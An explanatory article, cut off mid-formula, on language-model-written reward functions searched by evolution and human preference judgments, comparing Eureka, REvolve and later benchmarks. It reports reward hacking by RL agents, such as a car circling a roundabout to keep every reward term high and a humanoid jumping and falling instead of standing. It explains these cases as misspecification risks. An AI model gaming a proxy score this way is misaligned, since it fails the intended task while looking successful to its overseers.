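# Human feedback in evolutionary search over reward functions, and the risk of reward misspecification

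## What is a reward function, and why search for one automatically?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest total score. The reward function determines the score by assigning a number to each action the agent can take in each state. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, adjusting them and retraining the agent until its behaviour looks right. Evolutionary reward search automates this process by generating many candidate reward functions, training an agent on each, comparing the trained agents, and building new candidates from those whose agents did best. Since 2023, large language models have written the candidates as short programs, and in some versions people watch the trained agents and decide which did better. The main danger is reward misspecification, in which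 a reward that differs slightly from what the designer wanted can produce behaviour that the designer did not want at all.

Take a car in a driving simulator. At each moment the simulator is in some state s, which includes the car's speed, its place in the lane and the positions of nearby traffic. The agent picks an action a, some amount of steering and of throttle or brake, and the simulator works out the next state. The agent's policy is its way of picking actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out an action. A rollout is one recorded run of a trained policy, which people can watch as video. A reward function for this car might be

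R(s, a) = w₁ · speed + w₂ · lane position + w₃ · smoothness + w₄ · distance to obstacles

Each term is a number computed from the state and the action. The lane term could be highest at the centre of the lane and fall towards the edges, and the smoothness term could drop whenever the steering changes abruptly. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. During training the agent drives repeatedly, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher totals of R. The algorithm uses no other information about the driving, so if the designer also cares how nervous the passengers feel and no term measures this, training will not adjust the policy for it.

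*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) gives two reasons not to just award an agent one point for arriving safely. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches the goal has to find the goal by chance, which can take prohibitively long. There are also many ways to accomplish a task, and some are bad. For example, a simulated humanoid can cover ground while flailing its arms or by rolling along the floor. So practitioners add terms that give feedback along the way, tune the weights, retrain the agent, watch the result and start over. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system that uses a language model to write rewards, cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by this kind of trial and error.

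*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems that automate the loop, describes the difficulty as a trade-off. A reward with many intermediate terms may be easy to learn from but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, while a reward given only for completing the task may match that intent well but be too sparse to learn from.

### Reward and fitness

The automated search depends on separating two scores that people often conflate when they talk about "the reward". Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took the distinction from biology. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but hunger, thirst and curiosity guide its behaviour from moment to moment. In their framework, the agent learns from the reward, while a separate fitness function scores the resulting behaviour without training the agent directly.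 For the car, the fitness might be the share of trips it finishes without a crash, or the opinion of people who have watched it drive.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues found that an agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from the fitness measure. The agent lives for 75,000 time steps in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Many beat the best one that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 on thirst. The useful range was narrow. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but led to low fitness, because they made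 drinking so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough.

In the notation of later work, the task of finding such a reward is the reward design problem:

R∗ = argmax over R ∈ ℛ of E[F(A(R))]

Here ℛ is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider, and R is one of them. A is the whole training procedure, including the simulator, the learning algorithm and the length of training, so A(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F is the fitness, a score for a run of that policy. E is the expected value, which averages F over chance differences between runs, such as different traffic or a different starting point. "Argmax" picks the R with the highest average, which is called R∗. Ma and colleagues take this problem from Singh and colleagues, as does *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), a system in which human judges supply F. Both change what F scores,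 from the agent's entire lifetime, including the period when it is still learning, to the trained policy.

The formula contains two nested searches. The inner loop trains a policy on a fixed reward, and the outer loop compares rewards by the policies they produced. Evaluating F(A(R)) once therefore requires a complete training run, and the amount of computation this takes influences the design of every reward search method.

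Setting R equal to F would make the outer loop unnecessary, but the agent can then score far lower on F than it would with a different reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird that forages in three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird cannot see it until it stands on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. On average, the bird ate 1.1 worms when the reward equalled the fitness, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward found. That reward gave most of its weight to doing things the bird had not done recently and only a little to eating. The bird's learning method could not represent which corridors it had already checked, so a reward for eating alone left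 it stuck, while a reward for novelty kept it moving.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between using a reward to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide behaviour. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. If ℛ includes the designer's own objective, the best guiding reward can never do worse than that objective. It does strictly better only when the agent has limits, such as too little time to learn, too short a planning horizon or a wrong model of the world. Since every agent trained in practice is limited, a reward that differs from the goal is not in itself a mistake. It may be what a particular learner needs, and a different learner may need a different one.

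Shaping rewards, in the strict sense that Ng, Harada and Russell defined in 1999, are a safer way to help a learner because they speed up learning while provably leaving the best policy unchanged. Preserving the best policy would not have helped the foraging bird, though, because the best one its planner could find under the fitness reward was the one that got stuck. Reward search drops this restriction and so loses the guarantee, which leaves F as the only way to judge whether a changed reward has led to better or worse behaviour.

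### Searching without a gradient

Most machine learning improves a system by following a gradient. The computer works out how the score would change if each adjustable number went up or down slightly, then moves all the numbers in the direction that improves the score. Bratman and colleagues do this for rewards with an algorithm called PGRD (policy gradient for reward design). It works only when the steps from the reward's parameters to the agent's behaviour are differentiable, meaning that small changes in the parameters produce smooth, computable changes in the behaviour. This is true of the small planning agents in their experiments.

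Gradient-based search fails when the fitness is a human judgment. If someone watches two clips of the car and prefers the second, their choice doesn't show how much better the first would have looked with w₃ at 0.31 instead of 0.30. The preference has no formula to differentiate, which is the reason Hazra and colleagues give for turning to evolution. Rewards written as code add another problem, because no small step leads from a program without a lane term to a program with one. One could still estimate a slope by training many cars on slightly different weights and asking people about each, but every estimate would require more training runs and more of the judges' time.

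Evolutionary search needs only scores or comparisons. It keeps a population of reward functions, trains a policy on each, gets a fitness for each policy and selects the rewards whose policies did well. It then makes new rewards from those. Mutation edits one parent, for instance by replacing the car's penalty on steering changes with a penalty on sudden acceleration. Crossover combines two parents, perhaps the lane term of one with the obstacle term of the other. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or a candidate is good enough. The search returns the best reward it has tried, which may not be R∗.

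Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is another way around the missing formula. People compare pairs of recorded behaviours, such as two clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model can score any new behaviour, so the agent can train against it without a person watching each run. Hazra and colleagues, who trace RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, object that it needs large amounts of curated preference data and that the resulting reward is a black box. In the rival method they propose, human verdicts serve as F and are used to choose among reward functions. The agent trains on readable code, in which an engineer can find the weight on speed and change it.

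### Reward search before language models

Researchers were evolving reward functions well before language models could write them. Singh and colleagues cite work by Ackley and Littman in 1991 and Uchibe and Doya in 2008, but they used exhaustive search for their own experiments in 2009. They divided the range of possible reward values into a coarse grid and tried every combination, which meant testing 3,240 rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent and 54,000 for a second world in which food sat inside boxes. In one version of the box world, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward still made opening boxes worthwhile, so the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them when food appeared. Trying every combination was acceptable because the worlds were tiny and the aim was to see what good rewards look like, but the method could not have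 scaled to a problem like driving a car.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the grid with genetic programming, which evolves small programs. In the same hungry-and-thirsty world, with the same two variables as input, the evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search because evolution could use values between the grid points. Adding irrelevant random variables slowed the search relatively little. However, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) reports that reward search might be most useful where environments vary or change, or where agents have short lives. A note by W. Langdon in his bibliography of the field calls the improvement in the unchanging world statistically significant but seemingly slight. That fits the argument about limited agents, since the plain task reward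 is already nearly good enough when the world is stable and the agent has plenty of time.

Researchers at Google then applied the idea to harder control problems, but tuned only the weights of rewards instead of inventing new ones. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Faust and Francis, with Hao-Tien Chiang and Marek Fiser, chose reward weights for robot navigation by how well the trained robot met the true task objective. Faust and colleagues extended the approach in 2019 to four simulated movement tasks, two of them for a humanoid, and trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time. They call the method evolutionary, but it has no parents or mutation. It uses a statistical model, fitted to all the weights tried so far and their scores, to choose the next set of weights. With one of the two learning algorithms they tested, tuning the reward improved the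 distance travelled on the hardest task, humanoid running, by 489% over tuning the algorithm's settings.

Their videos are more telling. A humanoid that was supposed to stand up ended up repeatedly jumping and falling when it trained on reward weights selected for the benchmark's standard score. With weights selected for the height it reached, it rose steadily to just above kneeling. Most people wouldn't call either behavior standing up, and someone had to watch the humanoid to notice the problem.

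These methods could only adjust or recombine the list of terms or the few variables that a person had supplied. Language models removed this restriction by writing the terms themselves. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds that most of the resulting programs are still weighted sums and that later rounds of search mainly tune the coefficients.

### Proxies and misspecification

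The car's designer has an intended objective, something like "get people where they are going, safely, legally and without making them sick". No simulator measures this directly, so the designer uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the objective. The four-term reward above is a proxy, and so is any fitness score that the designer can compute or collect.

A proxy is misspecified when it differs from the intended objective in a way that can change which behaviour scores best. For example, if the car's weight on speed is too high relative to its weight on distance to obstacles, squeezing past a cyclist may score higher than waiting behind one. Doubling all four of the car's weights is not misspecification, because it changes every reward but not the ranking of behaviours.

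The consequences depend on how far training optimises the reward. Early on, the car learns to move at 40 km/h instead of crawling, and both the reward and the driving improve. Later, the car can raise the speed term further only by breaking the speed limit. From that point, the reward keeps rising while the driving gets worse. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the intended objective.

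Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, is behaviour that scores well on a proxy while failing the intended objective. For example, the car could circle a quiet roundabout for the rest of the run. All four reward terms would be high because its speed is steady, it stays in the middle of its lane, its steering hardly changes and there is nothing nearby to hit. But the car would never take its passengers to their destination.

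Whether an evolutionary search keeps that reward function depends on the fitness function F. If F counts completed trips, the roundabout car scores zero and the search discards its reward, as intended. If F comes from people comparing video segments of 30 to 40 seconds, as in the driving experiments of Hazra and colleagues, a judge could see half a minute of calm, competent driving and vote for it. The outer loop can correct a bad reward only if the fault lowers the fitness score. Otherwise, the search will select the faulty reward for its high fitness, just as it selects good ones, and training more candidates gives it more chances to find such a reward.

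## How does evolutionary search over reward programs work?

A language model can write a plausible reward program from a short description of the task, but testing the program takes a full training run. Search methods differ mainly in how they use the results of those runs. Eureka keeps only the best program from each round, while REvolve keeps a population of programs and breeds new ones from it. The evidence that keeping a population helps is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the method.

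### Eureka, round by round

Eureka first gives the language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward function. A script trims the code to the parts that define the state and action variables, which keeps it short enough for the prompt and hides the simulator's internals. The trimmed code gives the model, GPT-4 in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the names of the variables it can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. The prompt also includes general advice, such as to return the value of every reward component along with the total, but no example rewards.

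GPT-4 then writes 16 programs independently of one another. Some crash, but rarely all 16. If each had an even chance of running, the chance that none ran would be 1 in 65,536. Ma and colleagues got at least one working program in the first batch for every environment they tried.

Each working program gets its own training run, with the same learning algorithm and settings. The benchmark's task metric then scores the trained policy, and this score is the program's fitness. For 20 of the 29 tasks, the metric records only success or failure.

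Eureka keeps the program with the highest fitness and produces a text summary of its training, called a reward reflection. The summary lists the value of each reward component and the task score at several points during training. The component values help explain why a reward failed, which the task score alone would not show. If one component's value barely changed, the agent probably never learned to influence it, and that component may need a different scale or formula.

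The winning program and its summary go into the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. The cycle runs for five rounds, so one search covers 80 programs. Each round builds on the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced something better. Eureka separately records the best program so far and returns it at the end. Since a single search can get stuck on a mediocre design, Ma and colleagues ran five searches from scratch for every task, or up to 400 training runs per task before the final evaluation.

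### What an edit looks like

One of Eureka's programs rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. Let r measure how far the object is from that orientation, and let d be the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. The first version was

R = exp(−20r) + d

After several edits it became

R = 0.5 · exp(−30r) + 0.3 · exp(−10d) − 0.2 · P

The edits changed a constant from 20 to 30, replaced the formula for the distance term, and added weights and a penalty P for spinning the object too fast. The change to the distance term matters most. In the first version, the reward increased with d, so the hand scored higher for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revised term is largest when a finger touches the object and shrinks quickly with distance.

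The new penalty is also flawed, because it shrinks as the object spins faster beyond a threshold. If ω is the speed at which the object spins, the penalty P is zero up to ω = 0.5 and exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) above that, so it is close to 1 just past the threshold and falls to about 0.007 at ω = 1.5. Spinning the object much too fast is therefore barely penalized, which surely defeats the purpose of a speed penalty. Eureka evaluates a formula only by the task score of the trained policy and has no step that checks whether the formula makes sense.

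By that measure, Eureka's rewards beat the reference rewards, which experts had written for the benchmarks, on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues also tested revision and detailed feedback separately, and both seemed to matter, at least with GPT-4 as it was in 2023. When GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts with no revision, the best of them did worse than the result of two rounds of 16. When the feedback contained only the task score, without the component values, the average normalised score on the nine tasks of the Isaac suite fell by 28.6%.

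### REvolve keeps a population

Hazra and colleagues object that Eureka is not really evolutionary. By the definition they follow, a search without a population or crossover does not count. Eureka revises the best candidate of each round and discards the other 15. This makes it a greedy search, which always takes the option that looks best now. If a reward with an excellent obstacle term and a poor steering term scores lower than one that is mediocre throughout, Eureka discards the excellent term along with the poor one. The search may then settle too early on variations of one design.

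REvolve has both. It starts with 16 programs from GPT-4, trains a policy on each, and gets fitness scores from people who compare videos of the policies in pairs. It then assigns the programs at random to 13 sub-populations, which breed separately so that one early success cannot take over the whole search. To produce each of the 16 programs in a new generation, REvolve goes through these steps:

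1. It chooses between mutation and crossover, each with probability 0.5.
2. It picks a sub-population at random, favouring those with higher average fitness.
3. It picks one parent for mutation or two for crossover from that sub-population, favouring fitter programs.
4. GPT-4 gets the parents' code, the judges' comments and statistics on the reward components. It then either changes one component of the single parent or combines the best components of the two.
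5. An agent trains on the new program, and people judge the result.
6. The program joins its parents' sub-population if its fitness is at least equal to the mean there. Otherwise REvolve discards it.

The admission threshold is the mean rather than the maximum because a program below the maximum may contain a component that a later crossover can use. Programs also occasionally migrate between sub-populations. The search ends after seven generations, or earlier if a policy drives as well as a human, and returns the policy with the highest fitness.

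In one example of mutation, the judges approved of a car's lane keeping, speed and collision avoidance but not its steering. GPT-4 changed the smoothness bonus from exp(−T · s/0.1) to exp(−T · (s/0.1)²), where T is a constant and s is the standard deviation of the last few steering actions. This raises the bonus when steering varies slightly and lowers it when steering varies a lot. With T set to 1, the bonus rises from 0.61 to 0.78 for a slight wobble (s = 0.05) and falls from 0.14 to 0.02 for swerving (s = 0.2).

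REvolve starts with 16 programs spread across 13 sub-populations. If each program is assigned independently at random, on average about 3.6 sub-populations start empty, 4.8 contain one program and 4.6 contain two or more. Crossover needs two parents from the same sub-population, so only this last group can use it in the first round of breeding. In a sub-population of one, the mean score is that program's score, so a new program must score at least as well to be admitted. Early on, then, REvolve resembles several small greedy searches running side by side. The sub-populations grow later, but even if all 112 programs in a full search were admitted, there would be fewer than nine per sub-population on average.

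Selection may also favor fitter parents only weakly. Each program's rating starts at 1,500 and changes with the judges' comparisons. In Hazra and colleagues' final evaluations, the ratings ranged from about 1,400 to 1,600. If the chance of selection is proportional to the rating, a program rated 1,600 is only 14% more likely to become a parent than one rated 1,400.

Hazra and colleagues tested the operators on the driving task. Mutation and crossover together produced the best policies, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. This supports their argument, since Eureka uses only mutation. They also report that REvolve beat Eureka on all three of their tasks, both with human feedback and with an automatic fitness score instead. But all of these results come from just two random seeds, meaning two runs with different chance events, and the operator test covers only one task.

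The searches were repeated so few times because training takes so long. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, so a single seven-generation search with one seed takes roughly two weeks of continuous training, or 5,600 processor-hours. The humanoid and robot-hand tasks took about 24 hours per generation. Eureka trains the same number of policies per generation, so keeping a population adds little except about 2.5 GB of storage per generation. Even a small improvement over a greedy search would therefore make the population worth using, but it is hard to establish any improvement when each comparison takes weeks.

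Hazra and colleagues print the driving reward program that did best in their search. Its comments say it rewards the car for keeping to between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, but the printed formula does the opposite. Its speed term is about 0.24 at 9.75 metres per second, the middle of the range, and about 1.76 at 7 metres per second. Because the program caps the total reward at 1, a car doing 7 metres per second gets the maximum however badly it steers, provided it doesn't crash. Either the printed version has lost a minus sign, or the search gave its top score to a reward with a backwards speed term. The second could have happened, because a car in the intended speed range can also reach the cap if it drives smoothly near the centre of the road, so the fault might have done little damage in training. Someone who reads the code can find the fault in a few minutes with a calculator, which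 is an advantage of writing rewards as code.

### Other ways to use the training runs

Several later systems keep the language model and the training runs but change how they choose what to try next. RF-Agent arranges the rewards it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a line of revisions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes RF-Agent as picking a branch by weighing how well the branch's rewards have scored against how little the branch has been explored, then prompting the language model for a mutation or a crossover.

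R* handles the structure of a reward separately from its numerical constants. It creates a quarter of each batch of rewards by inserting a component of one stored reward into another, without calling the language model. To set the constants, the language model writes small critic programs that compare stretches of recorded behaviour, and R* adjusts each reward until its comparisons match those of the critics.

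Another approach avoids most of the training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rewards that teach a robot to move through crowds. The first stage ranks recorded trips by a fixed rule based on success, progress and collisions, then checks how closely each candidate reward reproduces that ranking. This requires no training and takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The second stage trains small policies briefly, and only the third trains full ones. With randomised pedestrian behaviour, the resulting robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, against 86.7% with Eureka and 89.4% with an existing hand-written reward. However, the first stage favours rewards that agree with the rule, so a reward that captures something the rule omits, such as how uncomfortable the robot makes people, scores no higher for it at that stage.

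In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent choose the search strategy. They found that fixed rules leave most of the training results unused. In searches modelled on RF-Agent's, over seven tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system, ARBO, stores every candidate's code, score, component values and error messages in files. The agent searches these files freely, keeps its own notes and writes the next batch of candidates. It cannot run the evaluation or alter the recorded results, and a fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, with 128 candidates per search, ARBO's rewards reached an average success rate of 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka.

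### Does the population earn its place?

Each of these systems performed best in its own paper's experiments, which used different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts published methods into a common framework called BIRD and compares six of them on simulated robotics tasks, up to 21 per method. The six are Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. CARD writes one reward per round, and RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's ratings of images of the trained policy. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, and each search ran with five or ten seeds, depending on the task.

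REvolve performed best on three of the four groups of tasks and did worse than RDA on the fourth, a set of humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. These results are the best independent support for REvolve so far, but the version in the benchmark differs considerably from the original.

| | Eureka as published | REvolve as published | REvolve in BIRD |
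|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Rounds | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Policies trained per search | 80 | 112 | 40 |
| Sub-populations | none | 13 | 3 |
| Source of the fitness score | task metric | human comparisons | success flag or reference reward |

With eight candidates per round, 13 sub-populations would mostly have had one member each, so the benchmark used three. It also replaced the human judges with automatic scores. REvolve's good result therefore supports its search procedure with larger sub-populations, but the benchmark did not test its use of human judgement.

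Even for the search procedure the evidence is mixed. BIRD also tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to those of Eureka, RDA and CARD to which it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness
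- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Neither keeping a population of 16 survivors nor splitting the search into two sub-populations clearly helped, though these features are supposed to set REvolve apart from Eureka. They may work only in combination, or REvolve's lead may come from something else. For example, its prompts draw on an archive of past rewards and contain a simplified description of the environment, while Eureka's contain the full source code. The benchmark does not separate these explanations. Feedback on individual components also showed no clear benefit, although it had seemed very valuable in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

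On ten manipulation tasks in the benchmark, Eureka did at least as well with a single round of 80 candidates as with the original Eureka's five rounds of 16. Average task success was 0.01 higher with the single round. This is the most awkward result for evolution in general, because a single round involves no selection, feedback or revision. The benchmark also tested other ways of dividing the 80 candidates, including 80 rounds of one. Starting with many candidates and tapering off, or the reverse, also made little difference.

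This seems to contradict the 2023 finding that revision beats extra first drafts, but the much better language model may explain the difference. On seven of the ten tasks, dividing the candidates into rounds differently made no visible difference even with only 16 candidates, probably because Claude Opus 5 usually wrote a working reward at the first attempt. On the other three, a single round of 16 did worst. Revision therefore still helps when the first drafts are not good enough and there are too few of them for a good one to turn up by chance. Better models may also make screening that takes little compute less useful. While developing its methods, the BIRD team added a check that each candidate gave more reward to an expert's recorded behaviour than to random behaviour, and the check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

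ERA-U and ERA-S are the other reason to doubt that a complicated search is necessary. The BIRD team started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks, mostly changing one thing at a time. The resulting method, ERA-U, has the language model describe its design before writing the code, picks the policy from the best point in training, and keeps the current best reward until another beats it. Its vision-language judge receives numerical information about the state as well as images, and scores on a continuous scale. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward or success flag instead of the judge's rating. In a pooled ranking based on head-to-head comparisons over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve. Excluding every task used in development did not change this order.

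Both recipes are greedy, in that they carry forward a single reward, which is what Hazra and colleagues criticised in Eureka. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the same team designed the recipes and the test, and because each new policy in ERA-U and ERA-S starts from the best one so far, while REvolve's policies start from scratch. But that head start did not clearly help when the team tested it separately, and RDA also has it but matches neither recipe.

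The results of Li and colleagues are even less favorable to REvolve. On the ten two-handed tasks, the automatic version of REvolve averaged a success rate of 65.5%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka. The gap was widest on catching an object underarm, where REvolve reached 29.8% and Eureka 67.6%, and on closing a door, where they reached 60.6% and 97.2%. Li and colleagues used a different language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and more candidates per search than BIRD, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. But a ranking that reverses when the tasks and the model change is a poor basis for choosing a population over a greedy search. The evidence better supports the simpler part of the method, in which a capable language model writes many rewards, each is used for training, and the best is kept according to a trustworthy score.

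## How do human judgements enter the search?

Many tasks need no human judge because a script can measure success, for example by counting completed trips or opened doors. Hazra and colleagues argue that driving is different because anyone who could write a good fitness function for it could write a good reward just as easily. This overstates the difficulty a little, since a fitness function only has to rank trained policies and can therefore be far cruder than a reward. Still, nobody has a pass-or-fail test for considerate driving or natural running, while most people recognise both when they see them.

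People can decide which reward functions survive, tell the language model what to change, or pick examples for its next prompt. The search system can also use their past choices to screen new reward functions before any training.

### Preferences as fitness

In each generation of REvolve, ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better clip in each pair or declare a tie. Hazra and colleagues ask for choices instead of scores because a judge's standards shift as the policies improve. A car that stays on the road might earn eight out of ten in the first generation, when most cars crash, but four out of ten in the sixth, so the judges would have to score the early cars again. A choice between two clips remains valid as standards shift, so REvolve can combine choices from every generation, including choices between an old car and a new one.

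REvolve turns the choices into fitness scores with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every reward program starts with a rating of 1,500. When judges compare the policies of programs A and B, whose ratings are σ_A and σ_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

This is 0.5 when the two ratings are equal and 0.91 when A is 400 points ahead. After the comparison, A's rating changes to

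σ_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating, and REvolve uses K = 32.

Suppose two new programs, each rated 1,500, meet. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1,516, while the loser drops to 1,484. The winner then meets a program rated 1,600. Its expected score is now only 0.38, so if it wins again it gains 32 × 0.62, or about 20 points. With a tie it would gain about 4 points, because a tie against a higher-rated opponent is better than expected, and with a defeat it would lose about 12.

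REvolve collects 1,400 comparisons over a full search of 112 programs, so each program appears in 25 comparisons on average. The system doesn't need to compare all 6,216 possible pairs.

### What an Elo rating means

A program's gain in a comparison equals its opponent's loss if both updates use the ratings from before the comparison, because the two expected scores add up to 1 and so do the two actual scores. The published ratings fit this. In the final evaluation, Hazra and colleagues had new judges compare six drivers, whose ratings add up to 8,997, which is 6 × 1,500 apart from rounding.

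The average rating of a fixed pool therefore stays at 1,500 however well its members drive. A rating gives a program's chances against the others in the pool, not its absolute skill, so if every car became twice as good, the ratings would not show it.

REvolve's search may stop early once a policy drives as well as a human. A policy's rating can show this only if clips of a human driver are rated in the same pool. They were in the final evaluation, where the human was rated 1,586 and REvolve's best policy 1,575. That 11-point gap gives the human an expected score of 0.52 against the policy, so their ratings are almost equal.

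The ratings of the surviving programs can also rise without any improvement in driving. A new program starts with 1,500 points. It might lose a few comparisons, fall to 1,460 and fail to enter its sub-population. If REvolve then leaves it out of later comparisons, the 40 points it lost stay with the programs that beat it. Ten such programs would add 400 points to the rest of the pool. A rising average rating among the survivors is therefore weak evidence that the search is working.

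The same feature undermines Hazra and colleagues' claim that the admission threshold, the mean fitness of the sub-population, keeps that mean rising. With fixed scores the mean could never fall, since adding a number at or above an average cannot lower it. But REvolve updates all ratings at the end of each generation, so the mean can fall even when every admission follows the rule. For example, if a sub-population with ratings of 1,540 and 1,500 admits a program rated 1,530, its mean rises from 1,520 to 1,523. If stronger cars then turn up elsewhere and each of the three programs loses 20 points to them, the mean drops to 1,503. This doesn't make the search worse, because the three programs really are weaker relative to the competition and it would be a mistake to keep favouring them on their old scores.

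Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results. If A beats B and B then beats A, each has won once, but B ends up about three points ahead because it was rated lower when it won. This gap is small compared with the noise in the judges' choices, but the order should not matter at all, because the policies have finished training and, unlike chess players, no longer change.

### Comments as prompt text

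A preference records that one car drove better but not why. REvolve therefore also has judges tick boxes, in the same interface, for aspects of the driving they found satisfactory or in need of improvement. A template joins the ticked items into a short text, so in the formal description the fitness function F returns a string of text as well as a number.

The feedback text is terse. In the steering example from the previous section, the only complaint was "smooth steering", which could mean that the car wobbled on straight roads or that it swerved in bends. GPT-4 had to guess which line of the program was responsible and what was wrong with it. Checkboxes also limit judges to complaints that the form's designers thought of. If a car creeps up behind cyclists and no box covers that, the judge can prefer the other clip but cannot explain why.

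Free text removes this limit. Eureka has a mode in which a person watches the trained policy and writes the reward reflection in place of the automatic summary. Eureka uses this mode to teach a simulated humanoid to run, with a person describing after each round how the gait should look and what to correct. It can also start from a hand-written reward instead of generating the first round of candidates, which lets a person contribute knowledge as code.

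Text2Reward, a system from about the same time as Eureka, relies even more heavily on comments. According to Hazra and colleagues, the language model writes one reward per round, and the search checks whether it improved on the last one. With only one candidate per round, people have no alternatives to choose between, so their feedback can affect the search only through the next edit.

A preference always changes the ratings but carries very little information, whereas a comment can identify a specific fault but helps only if the language model turns it into the right change to the code. REvolve is fairly safe against misread comments, and safer than a system that revises a single reward, because an edited program must still win comparisons to survive.

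### Best and worst examples

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in-context preference learning in *ICPL*. GPT-4 writes six working reward programs, and the method trains an agent on each. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst, without giving ratings or comments. The next prompt includes the two corresponding programs, labelled as a good and a bad example, and GPT-4 has to infer what separates them and write six more. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five round winners.

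The person contributes only the choices. Besides the two programs, the prompt includes the values of their reward components during training, the training histories of all earlier winners, and a separate language model's description of how each winner differed from the one before it.

Yu and colleagues express human effort as a number of pairwise comparisons so they can compare it with the effort other methods require. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

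Finding the worst video takes 20 of the 49 comparisons, and these may not help much. Yu and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts of the prompt removed, using the benchmark's task score in place of a person. When they removed the bad examples from a version that already lacked the training histories and the descriptions of differences, the score rose on four of the nine tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on two. Results varied a lot between runs, so this doesn't show that bad examples are useless, but there is no clear evidence that they help.

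Picking the best video lets people reward promise as well as current performance. In one trial, a volunteer was guiding a humanoid towards a human-like jump. The robot usually got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer passed over this solution and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the floor. A fitness score based on height would have favoured the one-legged jump. Judges in REvolve could also reward promise when they make comparisons, but they are choosing which car drives better now, so a program with a promising but clumsy policy would lose rating points.

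### Preferences as a filter

All the methods described so far train an agent before anyone judges the reward. Previously collected preferences make it possible to judge a reward earlier. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025; not the Ma who led Eureka) tried this in a realistic racing game. They gave the language model a deliberately vague task, which was to win races while following the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship.

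In each of four rounds, the language model writes ten reward functions, and a filter selects five for training. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then compares all ten pairs of the five trained agents, using video and recorded data such as the cars' movements. The system ranks the agents from these comparisons, and a person watches only the winner and writes a comment for the next prompt. In the experiments, that person was one of the researchers.

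The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model. Like Elo, it relates the chance of winning to the gap in strength, but it fits all the results at once, so their order does not matter. This makes it a better choice than Elo for a finished set of comparisons between fixed policies.

The filter works on preferences from earlier rounds. For each recorded pair of driving segments, it computes the average reward that a new program would have given to each one, and checks whether the preferred segment comes out higher. If the program agrees with P of the n recorded preferences, its score is

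(2P − n) / n

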